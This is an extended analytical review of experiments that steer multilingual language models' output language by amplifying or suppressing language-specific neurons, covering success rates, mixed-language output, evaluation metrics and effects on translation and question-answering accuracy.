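One question in 32 is already in the target language, so a model that always answers in the language of the question scores 3.1%. Steering toward Tibetan barely exceeds that score in Llama 3.1, and in Aya both Tibetan and Kazakh fall below it. Tibetan has more language-specific neurons than any other language in the base version of Llama 3.1, so the number of neurons is evidently not the obstacle.

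A shortage of training text doesn't explain every failure either. Danish reaches only 38% in Llama 3.1, although the benchmark lists it as better resourced than Maltese or Swahili. The language classifier recognized Danish in 93% of answers when the researchers steered the same model by another method, so classifier error doesn't explain the low score.

Neuron steering beat the instruction by 25 points in Llama 3.1, but Aya followed the instruction so well that steering gave no improvement on average. Llama 3.1's average with the instruction was low partly because it mostly kept to the language of the question when told to write in a widely used language, especially English, but it complied with over 90% of instructions to write Georgian, Maltese or Swahili. Steering was weakest in these three languages, so a developer who wants answers in Maltese would do better to instruct the model than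 to steer it.

The rate rose from 55% in the earlier experiment to 80% in *CLaS-Bench*, but the second test used longer questions, a different set of languages and the instruction-tuned model. Any of these could have raised the rate, so the rise doesn't show that the method improved. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cites the benchmark's LAPE result as 80.1, but that figure is the Language Steering Score, which combines language and relevance, and not the 80% rate. The score is unrelated to the Language Steering Shift, which has the same initials.

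### Which language appears when others are suppressed

If suppressing English were enough to produce French, an experimenter would hardly need amplification. Gurgurov and colleagues tested what happens without it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 70 English questions and suppressed the neurons of one widely used language after another:

| Languages suppressed | Other languages that appeared |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
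| English and French | Mainly Russian, some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as well | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| German, Russian and Arabic as well | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

Some answers were still in English, Spanish and French even after the researchers suppressed those languages' neurons. Mistral Nemo behaved similarly, though the order of languages differed somewhat.

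Gurgurov and colleagues describe this as a fallback mechanism, in which the model switches to the next most probable language, but no dedicated mechanism is needed to explain it. The model always picks from the highest-scoring tokens, so if the scores of English tokens fall far enough, it picks tokens of another language. The order in which languages appear doesn't depend only on how probable each one was originally, because related languages share neurons. Suppressing French probably also weakened Spanish and Italian, which may be why Russian came to dominate at the second step.

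The best steering schemes suppress the prompt's language while amplifying the target language. When the target's neurons have little effect, as with Tibetan, suppression may make the model fall back to a third language. Measuring this would require reporting which languages the wrong answers are in, as well as the success rate.

### When the prompt names a language

Most people who want a model to reply in French will write "answer in French" in the prompt. Such an instruction can conflict with steering or support it, and researchers have tested both cases.

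Kojima and colleagues tested what happens in Llama 2 7B when the prompt names one language and the amplified neurons belong to another. When the prompt asked for a German translation, amplifying the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese neurons produced the corresponding language in at most 3% of cases. With the vaguer prompt, amplifying the same neurons had worked in 58% to 77% of cases. When the prompt asked for Japanese, steering toward German, Spanish or French also failed, but steering toward Chinese succeeded in 96% of cases. They suggest that naming a language activates that language's neurons, which offset the effect of the amplified ones.

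Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested the supporting case, which is closer to what a developer would want. They named the target language in an English prompt and amplified that language's neurons in four instruction-tuned models. The tasks, in each of six languages, were answering 400 questions from the Dolly dataset and summarizing 888 news articles from XL-Sum. The researchers selected neurons by AP score because it did slightly better than LAPE in a preliminary test on Llama 2, where 1.6% of Japanese summaries switched to the right language with AP neurons and 0.1% with LAPE neurons.

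Their measure is the share of answers in the wrong language, so a negative change is an improvement. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged over the six languages from their individual results:

| Model | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | −4.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | −3.0 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | −8.2 | −3.5 |
| All four | −4.5 | −0.5 |

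The largest gains came from BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, in Japanese, where wrong-language output fell from 72% to 25% on questions and from 85% to 46% on summaries. But the same model's wrong-language output rose from 13% to 34% on Indonesian summaries. Llama 2 13B also produced more wrong-language output on summaries, rising from 18% to 31% in Chinese and from 17% to 28% in Indonesian.

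Xie and colleagues report an average reduction in wrong-language output of 0.83%, which doesn't match the results they print. The plain mean reduction over the 48 combinations of model, language and task is 2.5 percentage points, from about 27% to 24%. Most of that comes from the two BLOOMZ results in Japanese, and without them the mean reduction is 0.8 points. The median is 1 point. Wrong-language output fell in 29 combinations, stayed the same in 6 and rose in 13.

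Even the median may be noise, because the paper reports eight of the summarization results again from side experiments with the same settings, and the two figures differ by up to 9 points. For example, Llama 3 wrote 2% of its Japanese summaries in the wrong language in the main results and 11% in the side experiments. The unsteered rate was 3%, so the first figure is an improvement and the second is clearly worse. Only the larger changes, such as those for BLOOMZ in Japanese, safely exceed this variation.

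Steering often had few errors to correct. Without steering, Llama 3 rarely used the wrong language except in Chinese and Japanese, where steering reduced the errors on questions from 14% to 7% in Chinese and from 7% to 2% in Japanese. By contrast, Llama 2 7B wrote all its Japanese, Chinese and Hindi summaries in the wrong language without steering, and steering corrected at most 2% of them.

Small net changes can also hide many switches in both directions. When Llama 2 7B answered the 400 Japanese questions, steering switched 78 answers to the right language and 62 to a wrong one. Of Llama 2 13B's 888 summaries meant to be in Chinese, 76 switched to Chinese and 204 to a wrong language. Most of these summaries were already in Chinese before steering, so far more of them could switch away from Chinese than to it. A developer might avoid some of the harm by steering only when an answer starts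 in the wrong language.

### Why a more probable token may still lose

To find out why so many answers stayed in the wrong language, Xie and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-scoring tokens at each step, with and without steering. They recorded how many belonged to the target language and how high the best of them ranked. When Llama 2 7B wrote Japanese summaries, steering in most cases increased the number of Japanese tokens or moved them up the ranking, but they often failed to reach first place. Xie and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, so lower-ranked Japanese tokens had no effect on the text.

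A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a summary should begin in Japanese, and for simplicity only three tokens are in contention. Steering raises the logit of the Japanese one, 日本 ("Japan"), by 2.5 or by 3.5:

| Token | Logit, unsteered | Probability | Logit, +2.5 | Probability | Logit, +3.5 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 12.0 | 71% | 12.0 | 51% | 12.0 | 33% |
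| A | 11.0 | 26% | 11.0 | 19% | 11.0 | 12% |
| 日本 | 9.0 | 4% | 11.5 | 31% | 12.5 | 55% |

The weaker push makes the Japanese token almost nine times as probable and raises it from third place to second, but under greedy decoding the summary still begins with "The". That word then becomes part of the input for the next token, which makes another English word likely. The stronger push adds only one more unit to the logit, but it changes the first word and perhaps the whole summary.

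This threshold helps explain why similar interventions can look very effective in one test and useless in another. The weaker push would count as a success on the Language Steering Shift as long as the Japanese answer became more likely relative to the English one. It would produce a Japanese first word 31% of the time if words were sampled at random, as in the experiments without a prompt. It would show no effect under Xie and colleagues' method, which combines greedy decoding with a wrong-language count.

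Their analysis is limited because a token's rank doesn't show how far its score is below the top token's. A Japanese token in second place might be behind by 0.1 or by 5, and only the smaller gap would be easy to close with a slightly stronger intervention. They also observed that target-language tokens sometimes became less probable, so the failures can't all be due to the intervention being too weak.

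Xie and colleagues propose combining steering with other ways of choosing tokens, such as sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. The model would then sometimes choose a Japanese token that ranks second. However, it would also be more likely to choose unwanted tokens when it is already writing Japanese, and Marchisio and colleagues found that high temperatures make language confusion worse.

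Another way to close the gap is to make the competing English tokens less likely. Xie and colleagues set the English neurons to zero and amplified only the target-language neurons that English didn't share. In Chinese summaries, wrong-language output rose from 4% with ordinary amplification to 38% in Llama 3, and from 29% to 55% in Llama 2 13B. Gurgurov and colleagues had found that suppressing the source language helps, as had *CLaS-Bench*. The experiments differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the conflicting results is that Xie and colleagues wrote their instructions in English. Zeroing the English neurons may have made it harder for the model to process the instruction that named Chinese.

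## What happens to the text: mixed languages, mixed scripts and lost fluency?

A success rate measures how many answers a classifier assigned to the target language, but not whether they are readable. The outputs printed in the steering papers range from clean sentences to words that exist in no language. Amplifying and suppressing neurons damage text in different ways, although one of the best-known examples uses both.

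### Amplified text

Tang and colleagues asked a question in Spanish while suppressing the model's Spanish neurons and amplifying its Chinese ones. The model answered in Chinese, but began with "Time管理", which joins an English word to the Chinese for "management", where a Chinese writer would put 时间管理. The rest is fluent Chinese advice about making plans and avoiding distractions. The stray English word fits the finding by Wendler and colleagues that English words surface in Llama 2's middle layers even when it translates between two other languages, though one word is weak evidence.

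Amplification alone produces similar hybrids. Kojima and colleagues had Llama 2 7B translate an English sentence that begins "Fortunately, drivers tend to behave". With the French neurons amplified, the translation begins "Fortunetement les conducteurs", although the French for "fortunately" is "heureusement". With the German neurons amplified, it begins "Fortun undoubtedly, die Fahrer". Both translations then continue in the target language.

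In all three examples, the hybrid comes at the very start of the answer. When the model generates its first word, its only context is the prompt, which is in another language. Once the answer contains a few words of Chinese or French, those words make more Chinese or French likely.

Early tokens also matter in unsteered models. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-centric LLMs*, Nie (2025) replaced the first wrong-language token in confused answers from Llama 3 8B with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced. This removed much of the confusion in the rest of the answer. An unsteered model often fails to recover from one wrong token, so the steered models may have recovered because the amplification continued at every later token.

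Other samples switch language later or keep mixing languages. With its German neurons amplified and no prompt, the smallest XGLM model wrote "I tend to be a wiener und am happier über meine runden". One of BLOOM's translations into German begins "Die Babylonians built each of their gods eine primary temple". Only the articles are German, and the word order is English.

Some failures that look like side effects of steering also occur without it. When steered with German neurons, XGLM answers a translation request with "Deutsch", but its printed answers to the same request without steering consist of the word "English". Steering changed the language of a wrong answer, and in one case the result was "Englisch". Similarly, BLOOM repeats the English source text with or without steering.

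BLOOM has high success rates in German and Japanese, but the text it produces is often incoherent. Most of the German samples written without a prompt consist of real German words in no grammatical order, mixed with invented ones such as "Ersatzalsacudrettallin". The Japanese samples are similarly incoherent and have placeholder symbols in the middle of words, probably because BLOOM builds some characters from several tokens and left them incomplete. Its steered French reads much better. BLOOM's training data contained very little German or Japanese, so it may have had little ability in either language to begin with.

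Steering can also change the text without changing its language label. Llama 2 7B wrote French only 7% of the time with its French neurons amplified, but several of the English samples, including a list of headlines about the Pentagon, open with «, the French quotation mark. Amplifying the neurons evidently affected punctuation more than words.

It is harder to tell whether steering causes repetition. With Spanish neurons amplified, XGLM wrote a list of South American countries that named Paraguay three times in thirteen entries, and BLOOM repeated "el problema de CiU", a phrase about a Catalan political alliance, until it reached the length limit. But BLOOM also got stuck without steering, repeating that "the traffic stream is a sequence of events". Kojima and colleagues don't report how often texts loop with and without steering, which is the comparison needed to identify its effect.

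A repetition penalty may have hidden the problem in other studies. Tang and colleagues and Gurgurov and colleagues both generated text with a penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. The samples that Gurgurov and colleagues print are clean but very short, such as "Ich komme aus Deutschland" ("I come from Germany").

### Suppressed text

The clearest example of mixed scripts comes from suppression. Tang and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B, in Simplified Chinese, to describe standing on the summit of Mount Everest. Unsteered, it answered in Simplified Chinese. With the Simplified Chinese neurons set to zero, it did three things that a Chinese writer wouldn't:

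- It wrote in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong.
- It followed its opening sentence with an English version of the same sentence.
- It wrote the mountain's name, 珠穆朗玛峰 in Simplified characters, as "珠my朗ma峰".

The missing characters in the name are pronounced "mu" and "ma", so the Latin letters roughly spell out their sounds. The model had written the whole name correctly in Traditional characters in its first sentence. It could therefore still produce the name, but no longer wrote it consistently in one script.

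Amplification pushes the model toward one language, whereas suppression only makes one language less likely and doesn't determine what replaces it. Here, the replacements were a related script, English and romanized Chinese, all within a few lines.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate answers to a set of open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The averages below are over the same six languages, each with questions in that language:

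| Change to Llama 2 70B | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.79 |
| Randomly chosen neurons set to zero | 3.78 |
| Neurons of the question's language set to zero | 2.40 |
| Neurons of the question's language amplified | 3.95 |

Suppressing the language-specific neurons clearly harmed the answers, while zeroing random neurons did not. Amplification did no visible harm on average, although the Vietnamese rating fell from 3.70 to 3.57. This was the easiest case, self-intervention, in which the amplified neurons belong to the prompt's language. The small gain in ratings may reflect fewer answers in the wrong language rather than better writing, and GPT-4 gave each answer a single overall rating, which can't separate the two.

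Suppression need not damage the text if the neurons are chosen differently. Nie suppressed neurons that pushed Llama 3 8B toward wrong-language tokens, rather than neurons that were active on a particular language. He scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the first wrong token. For each language, he then zeroed the 100 neurons whose scores dropped most from Llama 3 8B to the multilingually tuned model. For most languages, the share of answers with every line in the right language rose nearly to the tuned model's level, and Nie reports no loss of fluency. He also zeroed far fewer neurons per language than the 5,153 Chinese neurons that Tang and colleagues had identified in their much larger model.

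### How many neurons the text can bear

The success rates of Kojima and colleagues stopped rising somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 overwritten neurons in each of their two groups, and then the text collapsed. Their printed samples from the smallest XGLM model show the stages. The table describes the German ones, counting both groups together:

| Neurons overwritten | Share of the model's neurons | Resulting text |
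|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% | Bulgarian, Japanese and English, almost as without steering |
| 20 | 0.01% | A few German phrases among English and Japanese |
| 200 | 0.1% | Mostly German, in largely correct sentences |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | Mostly German, with grammatical errors and some English |
| 20,000 | 9% | German words without sentence structure, and loops |
| 200,000 | 90% | A row of opening brackets |

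The success rates in the previous section come from the setting in the fourth row, 2,000 neurons. Judging by the few samples, the German was cleaner with 200 neurons than with 2,000. An experimenter who chooses the number of neurons by the language label alone could therefore easily choose too many.

At 20,000 neurons, the output in several languages breaks down into their most common short words. The German text repeats "für eine" and "von", the Japanese consists largely of grammatical particles such as に and を, and the English contains phrases like "we have another the". This would make sense if the overwritten neurons raised the probability of whatever is frequent in a language. Because their values are fixed, they have the same effect at every token, and with enough of them that effect could outweigh the context that normally determines the next word. The Spanish samples held up better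 and still contained whole clauses, so the limit differs between languages.

All these results come from overwriting activations with a typical value for the target language. They don't show how many neurons can be changed before the text degrades when the experimenter adds to the activations instead, or when the model is larger.

### Perplexity under amplification

Rahmanisa and colleagues looked for more general damage by measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. They set the language-specific neurons of six models to the recorded maximum and tested each model on sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations.

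Amplifying a language's neurons on text in that same language (self-intervention) modestly lowered perplexity in most languages, meaning the model predicted the text slightly better. Amplifying a different language's neurons (cross-intervention) tended to raise perplexity, especially in the smaller models. Using a related language didn't reliably help. Amplifying Malay neurons on Indonesian text, or the reverse, didn't lower perplexity, but amplifying French neurons on English text sometimes did.

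The effect on perplexity also depended on which neurons were amplified. A less specific set included every neuron that had been active in all recorded sentences of a language, even if it was also active in other languages. Amplifying this set raised perplexity more in cross-intervention than amplifying the more specific neurons did, and barely lowered it in self-intervention.

The self-intervention result is reassuring, because forcing thousands of activations to a maximum could easily have ruined the model's predictions. But the models were predicting sentences written by people, so each prediction started from correct text. When a model generates text, it has to continue from its own mistakes. For example, after starting a sentence with the nonexistent word "Fortunetement", it has to continue that sentence.

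The rise in perplexity under cross-intervention could come from real damage or from steering that works as intended, and the measurement can't distinguish the two. If amplifying French neurons makes French words more likely, English words must become less likely, so perplexity on English text goes up.

Measuring the perplexity of the steered output itself, as Nie did, avoids the first problem but introduces another, because repetitive text is easy to predict. If a model gives each repeated "gesch" in a loop a probability of 0.95, the loop has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Normal prose in which each token has a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, which is a worse score than the useless loop gets. Low perplexity is therefore evidence of fluency only if the text doesn't loop.

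### What a language label misses

Most success rates for steering are based on one fastText label per response. FastText averages its evidence over the whole text, so a few foreign words hardly change the result. At the threshold of 0.5 that Kojima and colleagues used, a German text with an English clause can easily pass. Output can also count as German without being a good translation. When XGLM translated into German, 38% of its translations counted as German, but BLEU stayed at 0.0.

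Kojima and colleagues measured the quality of text written without a prompt by computing its BLEU score against all 500 recorded texts in the target language, but they included only the outputs that fastText had already assigned to that language. Suppose 90 of 100 texts count as Spanish at a low dose, with an average BLEU of 10. At a higher dose, only 30 still count as Spanish, but they average 12. The quality score has gone up even though 70 texts have failed the language check, so it has to be read together with the share of texts that passed. Their translation scores avoid this problem because they include every output, but they cover only the first line of each, so errors after a line break aren't counted.

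More detailed checks exist. Marchisio and colleagues introduced the best-known ones in 2024, for ordinary models:

- Line accuracy is the share of all lines that are in the right language.
- The line-level pass rate is the share of responses in which every line is.
- The word-level pass rate takes the responses that passed the line check and gives the share without stray English words. It covers only languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, because English words are easy to spot there.

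Suppose a model writes ten responses of five lines each in Japanese. Four responses contain one English line each, and three of the other six contain a stray English word. If each response were given a single language label, all ten would probably be labeled Japanese. Line accuracy is 92%, because 46 of the 50 lines count as Japanese. The line-level pass rate is 60%, because six responses have no English line. The word-level pass rate covers only those six and is 50%, because three of them have no stray English word. Those three are the only responses entirely in Japanese.

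*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check because existing language classifiers can't reliably detect a single foreign character. It counts a response as mixed if it contains any character from an unwanted script. The paper's example is an English sentence with the Chinese word 系统 ("system") in the middle.

A script check can't see mixing between languages that share an alphabet, and no check of language detects repetition. Applied to the examples above, the checks would probably perform like this:

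| Problem in the text | One label per response | Label per line | Search for English words | Search for foreign scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Time管理" in a Chinese answer | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Fortunetement" in a French answer | Missed | Missed | Not applicable | Missed |
| Traditional characters in a Simplified Chinese answer | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless it separates the two character sets |
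| An endless list of countries in Spanish | Missed | Missed | Not applicable | Missed |

Nie's study shows that line-level checks work on text from a model with altered neurons, but it covers only suppression. Deng and colleagues applied their script check to models without neuron steering, which provides a rough baseline. In a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, for example, 0.74% of responses contained unwanted Chinese and 3.45% contained unwanted Korean.

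The four main studies of amplification discussed here, by Tang, Kojima, Rahmanisa, Gurgurov and their colleagues, give no comparable figure for how often steered text mixes languages or scripts, and they don't report how human readers rate its fluency. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the quality and fluency of their outputs "remain underexplored", especially in languages with less training data. The printed samples show that mixing happens, but researchers chose them as illustrations, so we can't tell from them whether mixing like "Time管理" occurs in one answer in three or one in a hundred.

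Part of this gap would be easy to fill, because Kojima and colleagues published their generated texts along with their code. Anyone could check the words or scripts in these texts and compare the steered ones with the unsteered ones. The result would apply only to older models and short passages, since the texts written without a prompt stop after 64 tokens.

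## What happens to the accuracy of answers and translations?

A steered answer can be fluent and entirely in the right language but still wrong. The effect of steering on accuracy varies widely, depending mainly on which language's neurons the experimenter amplifies. Self-intervention amplifies the neurons of the task's own language, which for a translation is the target language, to make the model better at that language. Cross-intervention amplifies another language's neurons, and the experimenter hopes only that the model keeps its ability.

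### When a better score only means the right language

BLEU, ROUGE-L, exact match and F1 compare a model's wording with a reference answer, so a model that switches to the reference's language gains points even if its answers are no better.

The largest gain that Xie and colleagues report appears to come from the model answering in the right language more often. When they amplified the Japanese neurons of BLOOMZ on a Japanese news summary task, the share of summaries in Japanese rose from 15% to 54%, and the overall ROUGE-L score rose from 0.02 to 0.08. If summaries in other languages scored zero, those in Japanese averaged about 0.13 before steering and 0.15 after it, a difference that the rounding of the printed scores could explain. The same model's score on Indonesian summaries fell because it used Indonesian less often. Steering lowered the share in Indonesian from 87% to 66% and ROUGE-L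 from 0.19 to 0.14, but under the same assumption the average per Indonesian summary stayed at about 0.21 or 0.22.

One remedy is to measure language and content separately. *CLaS-Bench* scores whether an answer is in the intended language and whether it is relevant to the question, then combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A model that always uses the right language but gives relevant answers only half the time would score 67, whereas an ordinary average would give it 75. The separate scores are still more informative, because only they show whether language or relevance changed.

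Another remedy is to test the model where it already uses the right language. Any change in the score must then come from something other than a change in output language.

### Translation when the prompt names the language

Kojima and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to translate 100 English sentences into German, naming German in the prompt, and also amplified the model's German neurons. The amplification raised the share of output in German only slightly, from 96% to 99%, but lowered the BLEU score by about a quarter, from 32.8 to 24.4. In the same test with Japanese, the share stayed at about 100% and BLEU fell by about a fifth, from 24.3 to 19.7.

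The same intervention had appeared to work when the prompt asked only for "a target language". Amplifying the German neurons raised BLEU from 2.6 to 17.7 and the share of outputs in German from 0% to 66%. If the other outputs still scored 2.6, the German ones averaged about 25. That is close to the 24.4 the model scored when the prompt named German and the neurons were also amplified, but well below the 32.8 it scored when the prompt named German without steering. The same calculation for Japanese gives about 18, compared with 19.7 with both and 24.3 with the prompt alone. These estimates are rough because they treat BLEU as an average over sentences, and the sample was only 100 sentences. Still, in both languages, steering seems to have produced real translations, but worse ones than the model could write.

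Rahmanisa and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale. They had six models translate from English and overwrote the target language's neurons with their recorded maximum. One prompt named the target language and the other didn't. The table gives BLEU scores for five of the 96 combinations of model and language that they print:

| Model and language | Not named, unsteered | Not named, steered | Named, unsteered | Named, steered |
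|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| SeaLLMs 7B, Russian | 4.8 | 16.4 | 17.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Turkish | 0.7 | 26.0 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish | 0.2 | 4.6 | 32.7 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Swahili | 0.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 | 14.9 |

Steering raised BLEU by 5.2 points on average when the prompt didn't name the language. When the prompt did name it, BLEU fell in 66 of the 96 combinations, and by 0.4 points on average. The French result for SeaLLMs is typical of the better cases. Steering gained 24.7 points, but naming French in the prompt would have gained 30.

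There are exceptions. In Qwen2.5 7B, amplifying the Turkish neurons worked better than naming Turkish in the prompt, and doing both worked best. Steering improved Gemma 2 9B's translations into Swahili, but only if the prompt named Swahili. When the prompt named the language, Gemma 2 9B lost 1.2 points on average, the most of any model. Its largest losses were in Turkish and French, which it already translated well. The two Qwen models gained slightly on average.

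The Japanese and Vietnamese results should be set aside. Even when the prompt named the language and no steering was applied, no model scored above 3 in either. SeaLLMs 7B, which was trained mainly for Southeast Asian languages, scored 0.6 in Vietnamese, so the low scores probably come from a problem with the scoring or the prompts.

Cross-intervention could also raise BLEU when the prompt named no language. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, amplifying Malay neurons raised BLEU for translations into Indonesian, and amplifying Indonesian neurons raised it for translations into Malay. Amplifying French or Italian neurons raised it for translations into Portuguese. The higher scores may not mean that the model wrote better Indonesian, because Malay and Indonesian share much of their vocabulary, so a Malay translation would match an Indonesian reference better than English text would.

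### Choosing between given answers

Tests with fixed options largely avoid the problem of output language, because the model only has to pick one. Rahmanisa and colleagues used three. XCOPA asks which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. XWinograd asks which of two nouns an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Include-lite consists of exam questions with four options, some of them about regional knowledge. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six models, with the lowest and highest model averages:

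| Test | Self-intervention | Range | Cross-intervention | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.5 | +0.2 to +1.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd | +0.2 | −0.8 to +1.3 | −5.5 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.1 | −3.3 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Self-intervention made almost no difference on average. Rahmanisa and colleagues report gains of up to 10% in some languages, and on XCOPA the languages that improved included some with little training data, such as Quechua and Swahili. But because the average is close to zero, large gains in some languages imply losses in others, and with so many combinations, a few large changes are likely by chance.

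Cross-intervention substantially reduced accuracy on the two-option tests. Guessing already scores 50% on these tests, so a 7-point drop from 80% to 73% removes almost a quarter of a model's advantage over guessing. On XCOPA, the larger model in each family lost more than the smaller one, possibly because it started with a larger advantage. The losses on Include-lite were small, and nobody has explained why.

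Amplifying English neurons consistently lowered accuracy on XWinograd. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may contribute to reasoning as well as to English. Amplifying their less specific set of neurons generally lowered accuracy in both self- and cross-intervention.

Removing the activity of a language's own neurons can lower accuracy a lot, even though amplifying them helps little. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested this on Belebele, a reading test with four options per question. Replacing the activations of one language's neurons with their average over other languages removed 22% of Llama 3.1 8B's advantage over guessing in that language, or about 5 points, and no other language lost more than 2.4 points. Le and Li found a larger drop in Llama 2 7B when they disabled neurons chosen for their effect on Vietnamese.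 Accuracy on the Vietnamese Belebele fell from 37% to 22%, slightly below chance. Disabling LAPE neurons changed the scores little, and about equally in every language.

The two findings are compatible. A model's Vietnamese neurons are already active while it reads Vietnamese. Removing that activity takes away something the model uses, but increasing it doesn't give the model knowledge of Vietnamese that it lacked.

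### Question answering after training in English

Mondal and colleagues report the worst losses from self-intervention. They tested whether amplification could improve cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies a skill learned in English to other languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of a task, then tested them on the same task in another language. During each test, they amplified the neurons of the language being tested by overwriting them with values recorded on Wikipedia.

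One task was XQuAD, in which the model has to copy the answer to a question from a passage. The table gives exact match, with F1 in brackets. The percentile score is the paper's alternative to LAPE.

| Model and selection method | Language | Unsteered | Mean activation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | Vietnamese | 41 (73.5) | 40 (72.9) | 31 (69.5) |
| Llama 3.1, LAPE | Hindi | 38 (64.1) | 40 (65.5) | 36 (65.4) |
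| Llama 3.1, LAPE | Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 10 (62.8) | 3 (56.1) |
| Llama 3.1, percentile score | Chinese | 56 (77.5) | 61 (80.7) | 56 (78.8) |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 42 (76.8) | 40 (75.0) |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | Hindi | 38 (66.9) | 35 (65.9) | 37 (66.6) |
| Mistral Nemo, LAPE | Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 24 (74.0) | 0 (61.6) |
| Mistral Nemo, percentile score | Vietnamese | 39 (74.6) | 11 (43.3) | 29 (63.9) |
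| Mistral Nemo, percentile score | Chinese | 47 (74.9) | 46 (77.4) | 20 (59.8) |

With LAPE neurons, Chinese exact match collapsed in both models, while Vietnamese and Hindi mostly changed by a few points. Chinese itself can't be the cause, because the percentile score's neurons, which are largely different, raised Llama's Chinese score from 56 to 61. But the percentile score isn't safer in general, since in Mistral Nemo its neurons left Chinese nearly intact at the mean but cut Vietnamese from 39 to 11.

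Exact match probably exaggerates how much Mistral Nemo's Chinese answers worsened. With mean activations, exact match fell by half, but F1 fell by less than a point. If the reference answer is "four years" and the model writes "four years later", exact match is 0 but F1 is 0.8, because two of the model's three words are in the reference and no reference word is missing.

Before steering, 47% of the answers matched exactly, and the rest contributed 27.9 points to the F1 score of 74.9. By a rough calculation, if the other answers' scores stayed the same, the 23% of answers that no longer matched exactly must still have had an average F1 of about 96%. This suggests that steering mostly changed the form of the answers, for instance by adding or dropping a character, and destroyed little knowledge. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives an average of 68%, so many of its answers must have changed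 more substantially. These are inferences from the scores, since the paper includes no steered answers.

Llama's exact match was 33 with its Chinese neurons set to zero, but only 10 with them set to their average for Chinese. F1 was about the same, at 63.2 and 62.8. In Mistral Nemo, setting the neurons to zero gave worse scores than the average on both measures. Mondal and colleagues argue that overwriting the neurons erases information the task needs, because the neurons do more than represent a language. The Llama result fits that explanation, since any constant value, high or low, removes the differences between tokens.

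The other task, XNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effects were mostly smaller on this task. With LAPE neurons set to their mean, Llama 3.1's accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 points in the three languages tested. Mistral Nemo's accuracy hardly changed in Vietnamese and Urdu but fell from 76.1% to 69.8% in Hindi. Across both tasks, models and selection methods, setting neurons to their mean improved 5 of 24 results and worsened 19.

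Training the neurons instead of overwriting them didn't help either. Llama 3.1 scored 80.1% on Vietnamese XNLI whether fine-tuning included its Vietnamese neurons or randomly chosen ones.

### Changed content in an unchanged language

Xie and colleagues named the target language in their prompts and found that steering barely changed ROUGE-L scores. Averaged over all models and languages, the scores rose by 0.006 on questions and fell by 0.001 on summaries. To check whether the content of individual answers had changed, they compared each answer with the model's unsteered answer using BLEURT, a trained measure of how similar two texts are in meaning.

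Of Llama 3's 400 answers to Japanese questions, 315 (79%) stayed in the same language but changed in content, as measured by a similarity score below 0.8. Xie and colleagues conclude that the neurons affect language and content together.

To support that conclusion, they would also need to amplify the same number of random neurons, which would show how much of the change is due to language neurons in particular. Under greedy decoding, even a tiny disturbance can change one early word and with it the rest of the answer, and two good answers to an open question can differ a lot in meaning.

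Their second comparison is more useful because it shows whether the answers improved. They measured each answer's similarity to the reference before and after steering, and counted a difference of more than 0.1 as a change. In Llama 3's Japanese answers, wrong-language output fell, but 19% of the answers moved closer to the reference and 18% moved away. In BLOOMZ, steering switched 58% of the answers to Japanese, but only 22% moved closer and 11% moved away. Most answers in the right language were therefore not measurably better than before steering.

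The overall results favour steering more than these two cases do. Averaged over the four models in Japanese and Chinese, 24% of the answers to questions moved closer to the reference and 12.5% moved away. For summaries, the shares were 9% and 8%. BLEURT can compare texts in different languages, but if it still scores texts somewhat higher when their languages match, part of the gain on questions again comes from the change of language.

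### Better ratings from GPT-4

The small average rise in GPT-4's ratings that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 2 70B under self-intervention hides differences between languages:

| Language | Rise in answers in that language (percentage points) | Rating, before and after | Change in rating with random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 59 | 4.16 → 4.28 | +0.26 |
| Vietnamese | 37 | 3.70 → 3.57 | −0.17 |
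| Japanese | 21 | 2.86 → 2.91 | +0.13 |
| French | 17 | 4.19 → 4.35 | +0.03 |
| Spanish | 12 | 3.51 → 4.02 | −0.16 |
| Chinese | 12 | 4.30 → 4.57 | −0.12 |

Indonesian ratings rose only a little and Vietnamese ratings fell, although these two languages should have gained most if ratings rose only because more answers were in the right language. Either GPT-4 hardly penalized answers in the wrong language, or the answers got worse in other ways that offset the gain from using the right one. We can't tell which from the printed ratings.

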